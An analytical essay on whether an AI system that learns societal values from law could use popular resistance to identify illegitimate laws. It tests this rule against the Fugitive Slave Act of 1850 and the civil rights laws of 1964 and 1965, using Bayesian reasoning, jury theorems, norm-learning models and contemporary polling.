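# Civil Rights Laws and the Inference from Resistance to Illegitimacy

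## Reading values from law, and the three statutes in the test

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial segregation and discrimination in restaurants, hotels, workplaces and federally funded institutions. The federal Voting Rights Act of 1965 targeted the rules and practices Southern officials had used to keep Black citizens off the voter rolls. White Southerners, and many Southern governments, organised against both. A century earlier, Northerners had resisted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which obliged federal officers, and ordinary Northerners when called upon, to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Northern crowds broke some of those people out of custody. A count of protests, refusals and violations would show heavy resistance to all three laws, though hardly anyone now doubts which of them deserved respect.

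Some researchers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to learn what a society values from its laws. Societies have passed bad laws, so such a system needs a way to give some laws less weight, and popular resistance seems like an obvious sign of a bad law. The three statutes are used to test whether this sign distinguishes the 1850 Act from the civil rights laws.

### Why read values from law at all

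AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. These are hard to specify because nobody can list in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation, and training covers only a small sample of the situations a system will meet. Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that lawyers have long worked on this problem. Legislators cannot foresee every case to which a statute will apply, and the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that may happen between them, so legal practice has developed broad standards, methods of interpretation and other tools for applying directives to cases their makers never considered.

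Public law is, roughly, the law that governs a whole society, unlike the private terms of a contract. Nay thinks it can serve as a store of "democratically endorsed values ascribed to state-action pairs". A state-action pair is a situation and something a person might do in it. For example, "a driver has hit a pedestrian" is a state, "driving on" is an action, and a criminal statute attaches a heavy penalty to the combination. Given enough of these pairs, a system could estimate how people rank the things that the statutes protect.

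Nay argues for learning values from law largely by comparing it with the alternatives. A developer who wants a machine to learn a society's values could instead survey the public, pay people to label situations as ethical or unethical, or write down the developer's own convictions. Nay objects that none of these has an authoritative procedure for combining many people's preferences into one answer, as legislation does. Courts then settle disputes about what the legislation means, and a learning system can check its reading against their decisions.

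One objection is that this describes law as democratic theory says it should be, while a machine can only read the law that exists. No enslaved person voted for the Congress that passed the 1850 Act, and few Black Southerners could vote for the legislators who wrote and kept the segregation laws. Nay concedes much of this, accepting that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly. He replies that law, properly parsed, is still the most legitimate source available.

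Nay's ranking of sources may well be right, but it doesn't show which laws are good evidence of values. The same city council may pass a segregation ordinance and a ban on arson in the same year, and the general merit of legislation as a source gives a system no reason to trust the ban on arson more. Anyone who adopts Nay's proposal needs a rule for *discounting*, which means giving a law less weight as evidence of values because something suggests that it is a poor guide to them.

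Wider voting rights would not fully answer the objection, because a statute can faithfully follow majority opinion and majority opinion can be cruel. A discounting rule might therefore be looking for laws that misrepresent what people value, or for laws that accurately reflect bad values. If a large part of the population resists a law, that is some reason to doubt that the law expresses what the population wants, but it is much less clearly a reason to think the law is wrong.

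### Evidence and constraint

Learning from law is different from obeying it, and *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, is about obedience. It defines AI agents as systems that can do computer work as competently as a human expert. Its concern is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to a user and willing to break the law whenever doing so serves that user's interests. The paper proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal actions even when instructed to take them, above all where agents exercise government power. This proposal treats law as a side-constraint. The agent pursues its user's goals within legal limits and need not learn anything about society's values from those limits.

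O'Keefe and co-authors draw here on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which a person takes legal rules as a guide to conduct. A person can do so without thinking the rules morally legitimate. The proposal does not call for perfect obedience. They are unsure which laws agents should follow, but they put central parts of criminal and constitutional law well ahead of minor rules, and they think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. They regard the moral legitimacy of law as imperfect, though greater in a republic than that of any other single source of values. They leave open how to prevent an authoritarian government from using law-following agents for repression.

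Suppose a country limits sugar imports, and everyone who has studied the limit agrees that it exists because domestic growers lobbied for it. A bakery uses an AI agent to order supplies and advise its owner. If the agent discounts the limit, it treats the limit as weak evidence that the public cares more about protecting growers than about cheap food. It therefore gives the limit little weight when the owner asks whether customers would pay extra for home-grown sugar. The agent still may not mislabel a shipment at customs. It has revised only its estimate of what people value, and the limit still binds the bakery because it was validly enacted.

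A law can also be good evidence of what people value even when they would forgive someone for breaking it. A speed limit is excellent evidence that people value safety on the road, but most people would forgive a driver who broke it to get an injured child to hospital. A decision to disobey needs separate premises about how serious the wrong is, whether lawful remedies remain, and what would happen if every agent reasoned the same way.

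Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on building AI systems around legal rules and methods, and discuss how such systems should treat unjust laws. They write that a "robustly aligned AI system will not comply with" laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak politically to challenge it. They also warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous and its application less equal. Over time, this could erode the rule of law, the principle that public and non-arbitrary rules bind everyone, including the government. One response they consider is to align AI systems with the human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates those rights.

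The 1850 Act is an easy case by this standard, since it supported slavery. But that verdict depends on already judging slavery to be wrong. A reader in 1850 could not have consulted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which dates from 1948, and a system today may likewise lack a standard that condemns wrongs only later generations will recognise. Resistance is therefore an appealing sign of illegitimacy, because a machine could count protests, refusals and prosecutions without first knowing who was right.

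### The resistance-based rule

No published AI proposal appears to give a law less weight because people resisted it. The rule under test is a reconstruction, so refuting it does not refute Nay or any other named writer.

Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, comes nearest. Johnston holds that effective democratic law should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of the people it affects, and he considers what to do when law and public opinion conflict. Society can reinterpret or amend the detailed rules to fit the core values behind them. It can amend the core values if the consensus has moved. Or it can reaffirm those values if bad actors, false information or irrational thinking have swayed people against them, a remedy that allows for the public being wrong. These are all tasks for citizens, courts and legislatures, and none involves a machine giving a law less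 weight on its own initiative. Johnston even ranks enacted rules above observed conduct in his slogan for AI systems, "do as we legislate, not as we do", which weighs against treating disobedience as evidence that a law is illegitimate.

A *resistance-based rule* lowers a law's weight as evidence of values when many people oppose or disobey the law. The ideas behind it are all in the literature. Nay admits that law partly reflects power, and Johnston sets the condition that most of the people affected should agree. Kolt and colleagues trace the authority of legal rules partly to broad support for the institutions that make and enforce them, and partly to social acceptance of the rules' content. Even if acceptance gives a law authority, whether resistance takes it away depends on how much more likely resistance is under a bad law than under a good one.

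"Authority" has several senses here, and confusing them leads to errors in the argument. A law has *legal legitimacy* when the proper body enacted it, by the proper procedure and within its powers. Legal legitimacy doesn't distinguish the three statutes, because the Supreme Court upheld the Fugitive Slave Act in Ableman v. Booth (1859), the public accommodations part of the Civil Rights Act in Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States (1964), and the main provisions of the Voting Rights Act in South Carolina v. Katzenbach (1966).

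A law has *sociological legitimacy* when people accept it as deserving respect or obedience. This acceptance can be high in one region and almost absent in the next. Baker's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* recounts that, before the Act passed, Senator James Mason of Virginia told the Senate that a stronger law would help the slaveholders, but that no law could take effect without the loyalty of the people to whom it was directed. Mason was predicting that the Act would lack sociological legitimacy in the North, without conceding that the North was right.

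A law has *moral legitimacy* if it deserves respect or obedience, whatever people think of it. Resistance is close to direct evidence about a law's sociological legitimacy, at least among those who resist. Treating resistance as a sign of moral illegitimacy requires a further inference, and the history of the three statutes is a test of that inference.

The rule can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a legitimate law that the rule marks as illegitimate, and a *false negative* is an illegitimate law that it leaves at full weight. The standard for legitimacy here is the present-day judgement that the civil rights laws were morally legitimate and the Fugitive Slave Act was not, and that judgement needs its own defence. A system that discounted the 1964 Act because of Southern resistance would commit a false positive and underestimate how much American society valued equal treatment.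 A system that left the 1850 Act at full weight would commit a false negative and record a claim of property in human beings as something Americans endorsed.

Changing how much resistance triggers the discount does not by itself solve the problem. A threshold high enough to exempt the civil rights laws may also exempt the Fugitive Slave Act, and a low one may discount all three. The rule works only if the Fugitive Slave Act met more resistance than the other two laws, or resistance that differed in a way a system could observe.

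### What the statutes required

What counts as disobeying a law depends on whom the law binds, and these statutes bound quite different people.

The Fugitive Slave Act had a basis in the Constitution, which provided that a person who escaped from labour in one state into another should "be delivered up" on the claim of the party to whom the labour was due. A statute of 1793 let slaveholders seize such people themselves and take them before a judge or magistrate for a certificate of removal. The 1850 Act, which President Millard Fillmore signed on 18 September, gave slaveholders federal help in enforcing such claims. Federal courts were few and far apart, so, as Baker explains, the Act authorised judges to appoint commissioners who could hold the hearings in towns without a federal court. Slaveholders could obtain an arrest warrant and have federal officers carry it out, or could still seize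 the person themselves.

The hearing had no jury, and the Act barred the testimony of the person whose freedom was at stake. It also prevented state authorities from intervening, so a state could not protect a free Black resident whom a claimant had wrongly seized. Northern members of Congress proposed amendments to give the accused procedural protection, but the final text included none of them. A commissioner earned $10 if he issued the certificate of removal and $5 if he found the proof insufficient. Opponents of the Act called the difference a bribe, while defenders said it covered extra paperwork.

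Other provisions applied to people with no connection to slavery. The Act commanded "all good citizens" to assist in its execution when their services were required, and marshals could call on any bystander, so a Northerner could break the law by declining to join a chase. Anyone who obstructed an arrest, attempted a rescue or harboured a fugitive faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. The slaveholder could also recover $1,000 in damages for each person lost, double the sum in the 1793 statute. If a prisoner escaped, the marshal was personally liable to the slaveholder, even when a crowd had taken the prisoner by force.

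President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964. It mainly regulated businesses, public institutions and employers. Title II prohibited discrimination or segregation by race, colour, religion or national origin in public accommodations: hotels, restaurants, lunch counters, petrol stations, theatres and sports arenas. It exempted genuinely private clubs and owner-occupied lodgings with five or fewer rooms to let. People who were refused service could seek a court order but not damages, and the Attorney General could sue where he found a pattern of resistance.

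Two titles affected schools. Title IV allowed the Attorney General to sue to desegregate schools on behalf of families who could not bring their own suits. Title VI prohibited discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that received federal money, and federal agencies could cut off funds to recipients that persisted. Title VII prohibited employers from discriminating in hiring, dismissal or pay because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It applied at first to employers with at least 100 workers and, after a phased reduction, to those with at least 25. It also created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which in its early years could investigate complaints and seek settlements but could not sue.

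The Voting Rights Act, which Johnson signed on 6 August 1965, aimed at a narrower group. Local registrars across much of the South had turned Black applicants away with literacy tests that they marked at their own discretion. The Act prohibited racial discrimination in voting everywhere and imposed special rules on places identified by a formula. These rules applied to any state or county that used a literacy test or similar device on 1 November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered on that date or voted in that month's presidential election. The formula covered all of Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, much of North Carolina, and a few places outside the South.

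The Act suspended literacy tests in the covered places for five years. The Attorney General could call in federal examiners, who judged for themselves which applicants qualified to vote, and local officials had to put those people on the rolls. Under preclearance, a covered government could not enforce any change in its voting rules until the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington had cleared it. In court, the government had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of racial discrimination, whereas the burden of proof had previously been on voters. Apart from prohibitions on intimidation and fraud, the Act placed almost no duty on private citizens, so the people in a position to disobey it were mainly public officials.

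## When resistance counts as evidence against a law

To measure resistance to civil rights laws, a machine would first need a definition of resistance. Opinion polls, records of refused service and state resolutions against a federal law are all evidence of resistance, but they measure different things and can give different results for the same law. The resistance-based rule therefore has three versions, based on what people think, what they do, and what their governments do.

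### Three versions of the rule

Under the *majority opposition* version, a system discounts a law if more than half of a *reference population* opposes it. The reference population is the set of people whose opinions or conduct the system measures, and the choice of population can determine the result. If all two million residents of one region in a country of ten million oppose a law and everybody else supports it, opposition is 20% in the country and 100% in the region. The system also needs a rule for counting people with no opinion. If 45% oppose a law, 35% support it and the rest don't know, the opponents outnumber the supporters but are not a majority.

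Under the *noncompliance* version, the system discounts a law if citizens, businesses or officials fail to do what it requires on more than a set share of the occasions when it applies to them. That share depends on which total is used. Fifty restaurants that turn away Black customers may be most of the restaurants in a small city but are a tiny fraction of those in a country. For the Fugitive Slave Act, a historian could compare the number of rescues with the number of people who came before commissioners, or with the larger number who had escaped to the North and were never arrested. The first comparison would give a much higher rate of noncompliance.

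Under the *official defiance* version, the system discounts a federal law if state or local governments, acting as governments, refuse to apply it or obstruct it. A legislature that forbids every sheriff in the state to carry out federal court orders has engaged in official defiance, whereas a sheriff who quietly ignores such an order adds one case to the count of noncompliance. Noncompliance and official defiance overlap for the Voting Rights Act because its duties fell mainly on officials.

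The versions can give opposite results. Most people may dislike a tax, yet nearly all of them pay it because employers deduct it from their wages. Most households may support a ban on watering lawns during a drought and still water their own after dark. A state legislature may denounce a federal law that most of the state's residents like. So evidence that one version identifies bad laws is not evidence that the others do.

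### What an observation of resistance is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the exact condition under which resistance counts against a law. Let I be the hypothesis that a law is morally illegitimate, L the hypothesis that it is legitimate, and R the observation that resistance has passed the threshold in whichever version of the rule the system uses. The *prior*, P(I), is the probability the system gives I before it observes any resistance, and the *posterior*, P(I | R), is the probability it should give I after observing R. P(L) and P(L | R) are the corresponding probabilities for L. P(R | I) is the probability of seeing that much resistance if the law is illegitimate, and P(R | L) is the probability if the law is legitimate.

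According to the theorem, P(I | R) equals P(R | I) × P(I) / P(R), and P(L | R) equals P(R | L) × P(L) / P(R). Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(R), the overall probability of resistance, and leaves the odds form:

P(I | R) / P(L | R) = [P(R | I) / P(R | L)] × [P(I) / P(L)]

The left side is the odds that the law is illegitimate after the system takes the resistance into account, and the last bracket is the odds before. The bracket between them is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the resistance if the law is illegitimate divided by its probability if the law is legitimate. Resistance counts against a law only if this ratio is above 1, and in the law's favour if it is below 1. If a million people would have protested whether or not the law was legitimate, the ratio is 1 and their protest is not evidence either way.

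Suppose, using invented numbers, that one law in five is illegitimate, so the prior odds of illegitimacy are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that illegitimate laws meet heavy resistance with probability 0.6 and legitimate ones with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so heavy resistance raises the odds that a law is illegitimate to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. That is a probability of 0.6, three times the prior. If the system weights each law by the probability that it is legitimate, which is one simple way to discount, the law's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

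If the system learns that the law takes away a dominant group's advantage, the estimate changes. People with money, offices and newspapers tend to fight for what they have, so heavy resistance might have a probability of 0.8 even if the law is legitimate. With the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio is now 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the posterior odds are about 0.19. The posterior probability that the law is illegitimate is about 0.16, slightly lower than before anyone protested.

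A system may not be able to tell which laws are of this kind. Suppose one in ten legitimate laws is of this kind. The probability that a legitimate law meets heavy resistance is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and the posterior is about 0.47. Averaged over all laws, resistance is still a useful warning, which may be why the rule sounds sensible. But its false positives are disproportionately laws that take something from a powerful group, as laws against discrimination usually do.

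The rule also treats the absence of heavy resistance as evidence that a law is legitimate. On the original numbers, an illegitimate law avoids heavy resistance with probability 0.4 and a legitimate one with probability 0.9, so observing no heavy resistance lowers the probability that a law is illegitimate from 0.2 to 0.1. But a segregation ordinance might go unresisted because the people it harms have no safe way to resist, and a system that used these numbers would still count the lack of resistance as evidence that the ordinance was legitimate.

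### The best case for the rule

The probabilities above are invented, so a defender of the rule needs some reason to think that people resist bad laws much more often than good ones. The most developed reason comes from an argument about judges. In *If People Would Be Outraged by their Rulings, Should Judges Care*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) considers a court whose ruling would outrage the public. One reason for the court to hesitate is *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns what is true. If most people think the court is wrong, perhaps it is. The constitutional scholar Richard Primus describes this as modesty in *Double-Consciousness in Constitutional Adjudication*. Judges make mistakes like everyone else, so they should pay attention when many others have considered the same question and reached a different answer.

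The mathematics behind this thought is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that a group votes by majority between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. It also assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and that the members' judgements are statistically independent, so learning that one member is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches certainty. In the same way, the more often someone tosses a coin slightly weighted towards heads, the more likely it is that most of the tosses land heads.

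If 101 people are each right with probability p, the probability that exactly k are right is C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. A majority needs at least 51 people, so the probability that the majority is right is the sum of this expression over every k from 51 to 101. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such people, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

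Suppose that 101 people independently judge whether a law is illegitimate, and that each has a 55% chance of being right, whether or not the law is legitimate. A majority will oppose an illegitimate law with probability 0.84 and a legitimate one with probability 0.16. The likelihood ratio is therefore a little over 5, close to the 6 assumed in the earlier example, and it raises the probability that the law is illegitimate from a prior of 0.2 to about 0.57. So if people are slightly better than chance at recognising unjust laws, and they judge independently, majority opposition is good evidence of illegitimacy.

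The argument gives much less support to the other versions of the rule. Under the same assumptions, every opponent multiplies the odds of illegitimacy by 0.55 / 0.45, and every supporter divides them by the same amount. If 40 of the 101 people oppose a law and 61 support it, that split is about 68 times as probable if the law is legitimate as if it is illegitimate. Forty per cent of a population can fill the streets and close the schools, but under the theorem the overall split of opinion is still strong evidence for the law. The theorem therefore doesn't support a rule based on the amount of disobedience, or on the defiance of some state governments, unless the people behind that resistance are a majority of everyone who has a view.

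### How the argument fails

The theorem applies only if there is a fact for the voters to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this the theorem's central philosophical commitment and notes that people dispute whether attitudes such as values and preferences can be correct at all. Anyone who thinks there are no moral facts cannot use the theorem to find out which laws are morally legitimate. The voters must also be answering the question put to them. A restaurant owner who opposes Title II of the Civil Rights Act because he expects to lose white customers is giving an opinion about his business, but a poll still counts him as an opponent of the law.

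The assumption that people are right more often than not can also fail, and then the theorem works in reverse. If each of the 101 people is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right less than 0.1% of the time. Sunstein accepts that a *systematic bias*, an error that pushes many people in the same direction, greatly weakens the epistemic argument. If the bias lowers each person's accuracy below 50%, a larger majority against a law is stronger evidence that the law is right.

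People needn't be poor judges in general for this to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person's overall accuracy as an average of their accuracies on particular kinds of question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member of a privileged group is right 60% of the time about nine laws in ten, and 30% of the time about the tenth, which threatens their own position. Their average is 57%, above one half. A majority of 101 such members will be right about 98% of the time on the ordinary laws and almost never on the threatening one. A researcher who checked the group's record on ordinary laws would mistakenly trust it on threatening ones too.

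The independence assumption fails just as easily. People who never meet can still make the same mistake because they read the same newspapers, use the same concepts or depend on the same misleading witness. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another but doesn't remove these common causes. It is more plausible that judgements are independent *given* the common causes. But the theorem then requires people to be right more often than not under every set of common causes, including the misleading ones, which is hardly ever true. Assumptions that make either independence or competence plausible tend to make the other implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry avoids this problem by assuming only that people's accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. This still implies that larger groups are more reliable on the whole,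 but not that a very large group is almost infallible, or that a group is reliable on a particular occasion when the newspapers are wrong.

Sunstein's other main reservation concerns cascades, in which people form their views by copying others. Suppose that 101 people give their opinion of a law one after another. Each starts out undecided and has a private impression that is right 55% of the time. The first two have a bad impression and say that they oppose the law. The third has a good impression, but two opinions outweigh one, so she opposes it too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so all 101 people oppose the law, but only the first two have contributed any information. The likelihood ratio for this unanimous opposition is (0.55 / 0.45)², or about 1.5, which raises a prior of 0.2 to about 0.27. If a system treated the same 101 opinions as independent judgements, it would calculate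 a ratio of more than 600 million.

Sunstein mentions moral and legal cascades as well as informational ones. People may copy a moral judgement, or a belief about what the constitution requires, as easily as a belief about facts. A region where nearly everyone denounces a law as unconstitutional may contain very few people who have studied the question. Some people may join in only because dissent is dangerous, so their public statements don't reveal their own opinions.

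*The Outrage Heuristic* (Sunstein, 2025) describes a case in which people agree closely and still go wrong. When groups of six or twelve people rated how outrageous a defendant's conduct was in certain personal injury cases, on a scale from one to six, each group's answers closely predicted those of other groups. Their outrage also predicted how severely they wanted to punish. Sunstein thinks this agreement comes from a shared mental shortcut, though it can look like confirmation from many separate sources. He thinks a criminal justice system built on the shortcut would make "serious and systematic errors" from a utilitarian point of view, which judges punishment by its effects on welfare. Someone who thinks wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer would count fewer of these judgements as errors. But Sunstein adds that people judge each case by comparing it with others in its category, and so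 produce patterns of punishment across categories that they themselves would reject if they saw them side by side.

### Reasons to heed opposition that are not evidence of error

Sunstein's second reason for judges to care about outrage is its consequences. A ruling might provoke so much hostility that it harms the cause it was meant to serve, or does serious damage elsewhere. Primus gives the example of judges who are sure that the constitution forbids a ban on interracial marriage, but who expect disobedience or violence if they say so. They might decide to wait, whether or not the public is right. If they discovered that every opponent of interracial marriage was reasoning badly, they would no longer have an epistemic reason to listen, but the danger of violence would be as great as before.

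The argument from consequences is therefore about prudence, and even then it has limits. Sunstein thinks there is a case for forbidding judges to consider outrage at all, because they may be bad at predicting it and may become too timid. He would let them consider it only in rare but important cases in which a ruling would be futile or would defeat its own purpose. An adviser to President Johnson in 1964 could reasonably have taken the risk of violence into account in planning when and where to enforce the Civil Rights Act. But a system that gave the Act less weight as evidence of values because of that risk would have mistaken the danger of enforcing equality for evidence about whether equality mattered.

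In *Well, should they?*, the legal scholar Andrew Coan argues that Sunstein leaves out a third reason for judges to care about outrage, which is respect for democracy. When a court strikes down a statute that an angry majority supports, it overrules the people as well as their representatives. Coan thinks this usually calls for caution, even if it doesn't always require the court to give way. On this view, the majority's opposition matters in itself, apart from any information it carries about the right answer and any trouble it might cause. Coan also objects to Sunstein's method of describing imaginary judges with different theories of interpretation and asking what each should do about outrage. Coan says the answers follow almost automatically from the theories, and the question worth asking is which of these judges real ones should imitate.

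Sunstein answers in *On Avoiding Foundational Questions* that scholars can divide the work. An economist can ask how the law might promote efficiency without first proving that it should, and a lawyer can investigate the original meaning of a clause without defending the theory that original meaning is binding. That is a reasonable defence of an article about judges, but it doesn't help a designer who has to write the resistance-based rule into a machine, because the designer must define "illegitimate" before assigning a probability to it.

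Coan's democratic reason also concerns an outraged majority that is defending its representatives' law against unelected judges. The resisters in this test were attacking a law that Congress had passed, so respect for democracy would ordinarily favour the statute, unless they could show that they were the real majority or that Congress did not represent the people the law governed. Following Sunstein, Coan confines himself to rulings that would outrage a strong majority of the American public, and he says little about outraged minorities. Neither the epistemic argument nor the democratic one was designed for one region's outrage at the rest of the country.

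Primus also proposes a role for public opinion that he calls constitutive, where what people think is part of what makes an answer correct. On the game show *Family Feud*, for example, contestants guess the most popular reply to a question, so the most popular reply is correct by definition. Primus finds similar cases in law. A court deciding whether printed matter is obscene applies community standards, and a court may ask whether most people would regard a punishment as cruel. He also argues that strong public opinion should sometimes carry weight in constitutional cases even when no text or precedent directs judges to consult it, though he expects this to change few results.

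Primus's distinction also applies to an AI system that infers values from law. What a society values depends partly on its members' opinions. Those opinions are at most an indicator of whether a statute is morally legitimate, and using them this way faces every difficulty that the jury theorem faces.

### Desuetude

Some legal systems let disobedience weaken a law. Under the doctrine of *desuetude*, a statute that has gone unenforced for long enough loses its legal force. Scots law applies the doctrine to Acts that the Scottish Parliament passed before the 1707 union with England. Most American courts reject it, but the highest court of West Virginia accepted a version in Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz (1992). Under that version, people must have broken the statute openly and pervasively for a long time, and the authorities must have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.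 The version covers only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, unlike theft or assault, which are wrong in themselves.

These conditions make desuetude much narrower than the resistance-based rule. Besides widespread disobedience, the government must have stopped enforcing the law, and a court must already be able to distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves from other acts. The doctrine also concerns whether a law still binds, and a law can stop binding without ever having been a bad guide to values.

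Even so, the doctrine could have removed a civil rights law. In 1873 the District of Columbia's local legislature made it a crime for restaurants to refuse people service because of their race. Officials stopped enforcing the law, and Washington restaurants went on turning Black customers away for decades. In 1950 a Thompson's cafeteria refused to serve a group that included the campaigner Mary Church Terrell. The company argued that the law was no longer in force, but in District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co. (1953) the Supreme Court held that the executive does not repeal a law by failing to enforce it. A system that used the noncompliance version would have given the 1873 law almost no weight, mainly because of the discrimination that the law prohibited.

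### Machines that learn norms from conduct

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes artificial agents that learn rules by watching who follows them. The agents gather apples for reward in a simulated landscape. The apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, and coloured markings show which agent owns each patch of ground. The model represents a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. One possible norm forbids agents to enter a square that contains apples on someone else's ground. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted.

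A newcomer doesn't know which norms the other agents follow. It assumes that they share some norms and that each pursues its own interests within those limits. It then watches them and uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of any norm that makes their actions more likely. If an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's ground, its restraint is hard to explain by appetite alone, so it is evidence of a norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents leave such apples alone 95% of the time if a norm forbids taking them and 50% of the time if none does. Each act of restraint then multiplies the odds on the norm by 1.9 and each theft multiplies them by 0.1, so one theft cancels between three and four acts of restraint.

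The method assumes that everyone else already knows the norms with certainty, a simplification Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge. With that assumption, their agents learned norms from far less experience than agents in comparable systems that learn from punishment. The norms also survived as experienced agents "died" and novices replaced them.

This is the closest existing model of the noncompliance version, because violations lower the probability that the system assigns to a rule. However, the newcomer is estimating whether a norm is in force among the agents it can see, which corresponds to sociological legitimacy, and the calculation has no term for whether the norm deserves to be in force.

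The model in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) suggests a correction to the resistance-based rule. It treats norms and personal desires as competing causes of what people do. Desires differ from person to person, while a norm applies to everyone in the setting, so an observer can pool evidence about the norm across many people. When someone profits from breaking a rule, desire explains much of the breach, so the breach is weaker evidence about whether the rule has support. The resistance of a restaurant owner who keeps his white customers by excluding Black ones is therefore weak evidence against Title II. Resistance from a dominant group had a likelihood ratio below 1 in the earlier example for the same reason.

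That correction needs information about who gains from a violation, and it still estimates which norms people hold. If one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners had arrived in a town where every restaurant excluded Black customers and every customer went along, the learner would have correctly inferred a norm of exclusion. These learners also comply with the norms they infer, so it would have begun to follow the colour line itself, and the next newcomer would have learned the norm from its conduct.

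## Majority opposition and who was counted

Pollsters asked Americans about both civil rights laws at the time, so the majority opposition version of the rule can be applied to them fairly directly. A system that counted the whole country would have left both laws at full weight. If it counted only the South, it would probably have discounted the Civil Rights Act but, based on the best poll available, not the Voting Rights Act.

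### National opinion

In September 1964, two months after Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, Gallup told a national sample of adults that Congress had recently passed a civil rights law and asked, "In general, do you approve or disapprove of this law?" 59% approved, 31% disapproved and 10% were undecided. Gallup's *Public Opinion on Civil Rights 50 Years After the Civil Rights Act* (2014) gives 58% approval for a second poll that autumn. Kohut's *Despite mixed views on civil rights in 1965, Americans largely supported Selma* (2015) dates that poll to October and puts disapproval at 31% again. Another pollster, Louis Harris, had asked a similar question in August. UConn Today's *The Civil Rights Act of 1964 Revisited* (2014) reports that just over half approved and nearly one in five were unsure, so at most about three in ten disapproved.

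When Gallup asked people who disapproved of the Act why, almost 90% said it went too far, but 6% said it didn't go far enough. That 6% is only about 2% of all adults, too few to matter here. If the public were more closely divided, though, a system that ignored people's reasons for disapproving could discount an equality law because some of them wanted more equality.

National support for a voting rights law was higher still. Johnson sent his bill to Congress on 17 March 1965, ten days after Alabama state troopers attacked civil rights marchers at Selma. Gallup interviewed people between 18 and 23 March and found 76% in favour, 16% opposed and 8% with no opinion. Harris (1965), in the New York Post column *Harris Poll* of 10 May, also found more support than opposition, but by a much narrower margin of 3 to 2. That is 60% of the people with a view, compared with 83% in Gallup's poll. Perhaps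 sympathy for the marchers had faded by May, or Harris asked a harder question.

A system could still find an apparent national majority against the Civil Rights Act by using answers to a related question. In October 1964 Gallup asked whether the government should enforce the law strictly from the beginning or try gradual persuasion first. Sixty-two per cent chose persuasion and 23% chose strict enforcement. Kohut cites another company's poll in which 68% wanted moderation in enforcing the Act and 19% wanted vigour. These answers don't necessarily show opposition to the Act. Someone may support compulsory seat belts and still think the police should give warnings for a few months before issuing fines. If a designer counted the answers as opposition, the rule would discount a law that most people approved of.

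### The South and the white South

Approval of the Civil Rights Act differed widely by region and even more by race, which Gallup's national figures don't show. In Gallup's September 1964 poll, 24% of white Southerners approved of the law, 66% disapproved and 10% were undecided. Among white people elsewhere, 61% approved and 28% disapproved. Among Black Americans, 96% approved.

White Southern hostility to the law was specific to civil rights, rather than part of a general dislike of the federal government. In *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?*, Kuziemko and Washington (2015) used individual responses to Gallup surveys to find out why white Southerners left the Democratic Party. President John F. Kennedy's approval among them fell by 35 percentage points between early April and late June 1963. In those weeks he supported Martin Luther King's campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, and proposed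 the bill that became the Civil Rights Act. His approval didn't change among other white people, and it rose among Black people. Kuziemko and Washington also found that in the 1950s white Southerners had much the same policy preferences as other white Americans, except on integration and racial discrimination.

Gallup's 66% disapproval figure is for white Southerners, not all Southerners. Black people made up about a fifth of Southern adults. If white adults divided as Gallup found and almost no Black adults disapproved, then about 0.8 × 66%, or 53%, of all Southern adults disapproved of the Act. That is still a majority, but it is small enough that ordinary sampling error could account for it.

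The South also had no settled definition. Kuziemko and Washington count the eleven states of the former Confederacy. Schwartz (1967), in *Trends in White Attitudes Toward Negroes*, a report for the National Opinion Research Center, counts sixteen states, including Delaware, Maryland and West Virginia, plus the District of Columbia. With a regional majority as thin as 53%, the choice of definition could change the rule's result.

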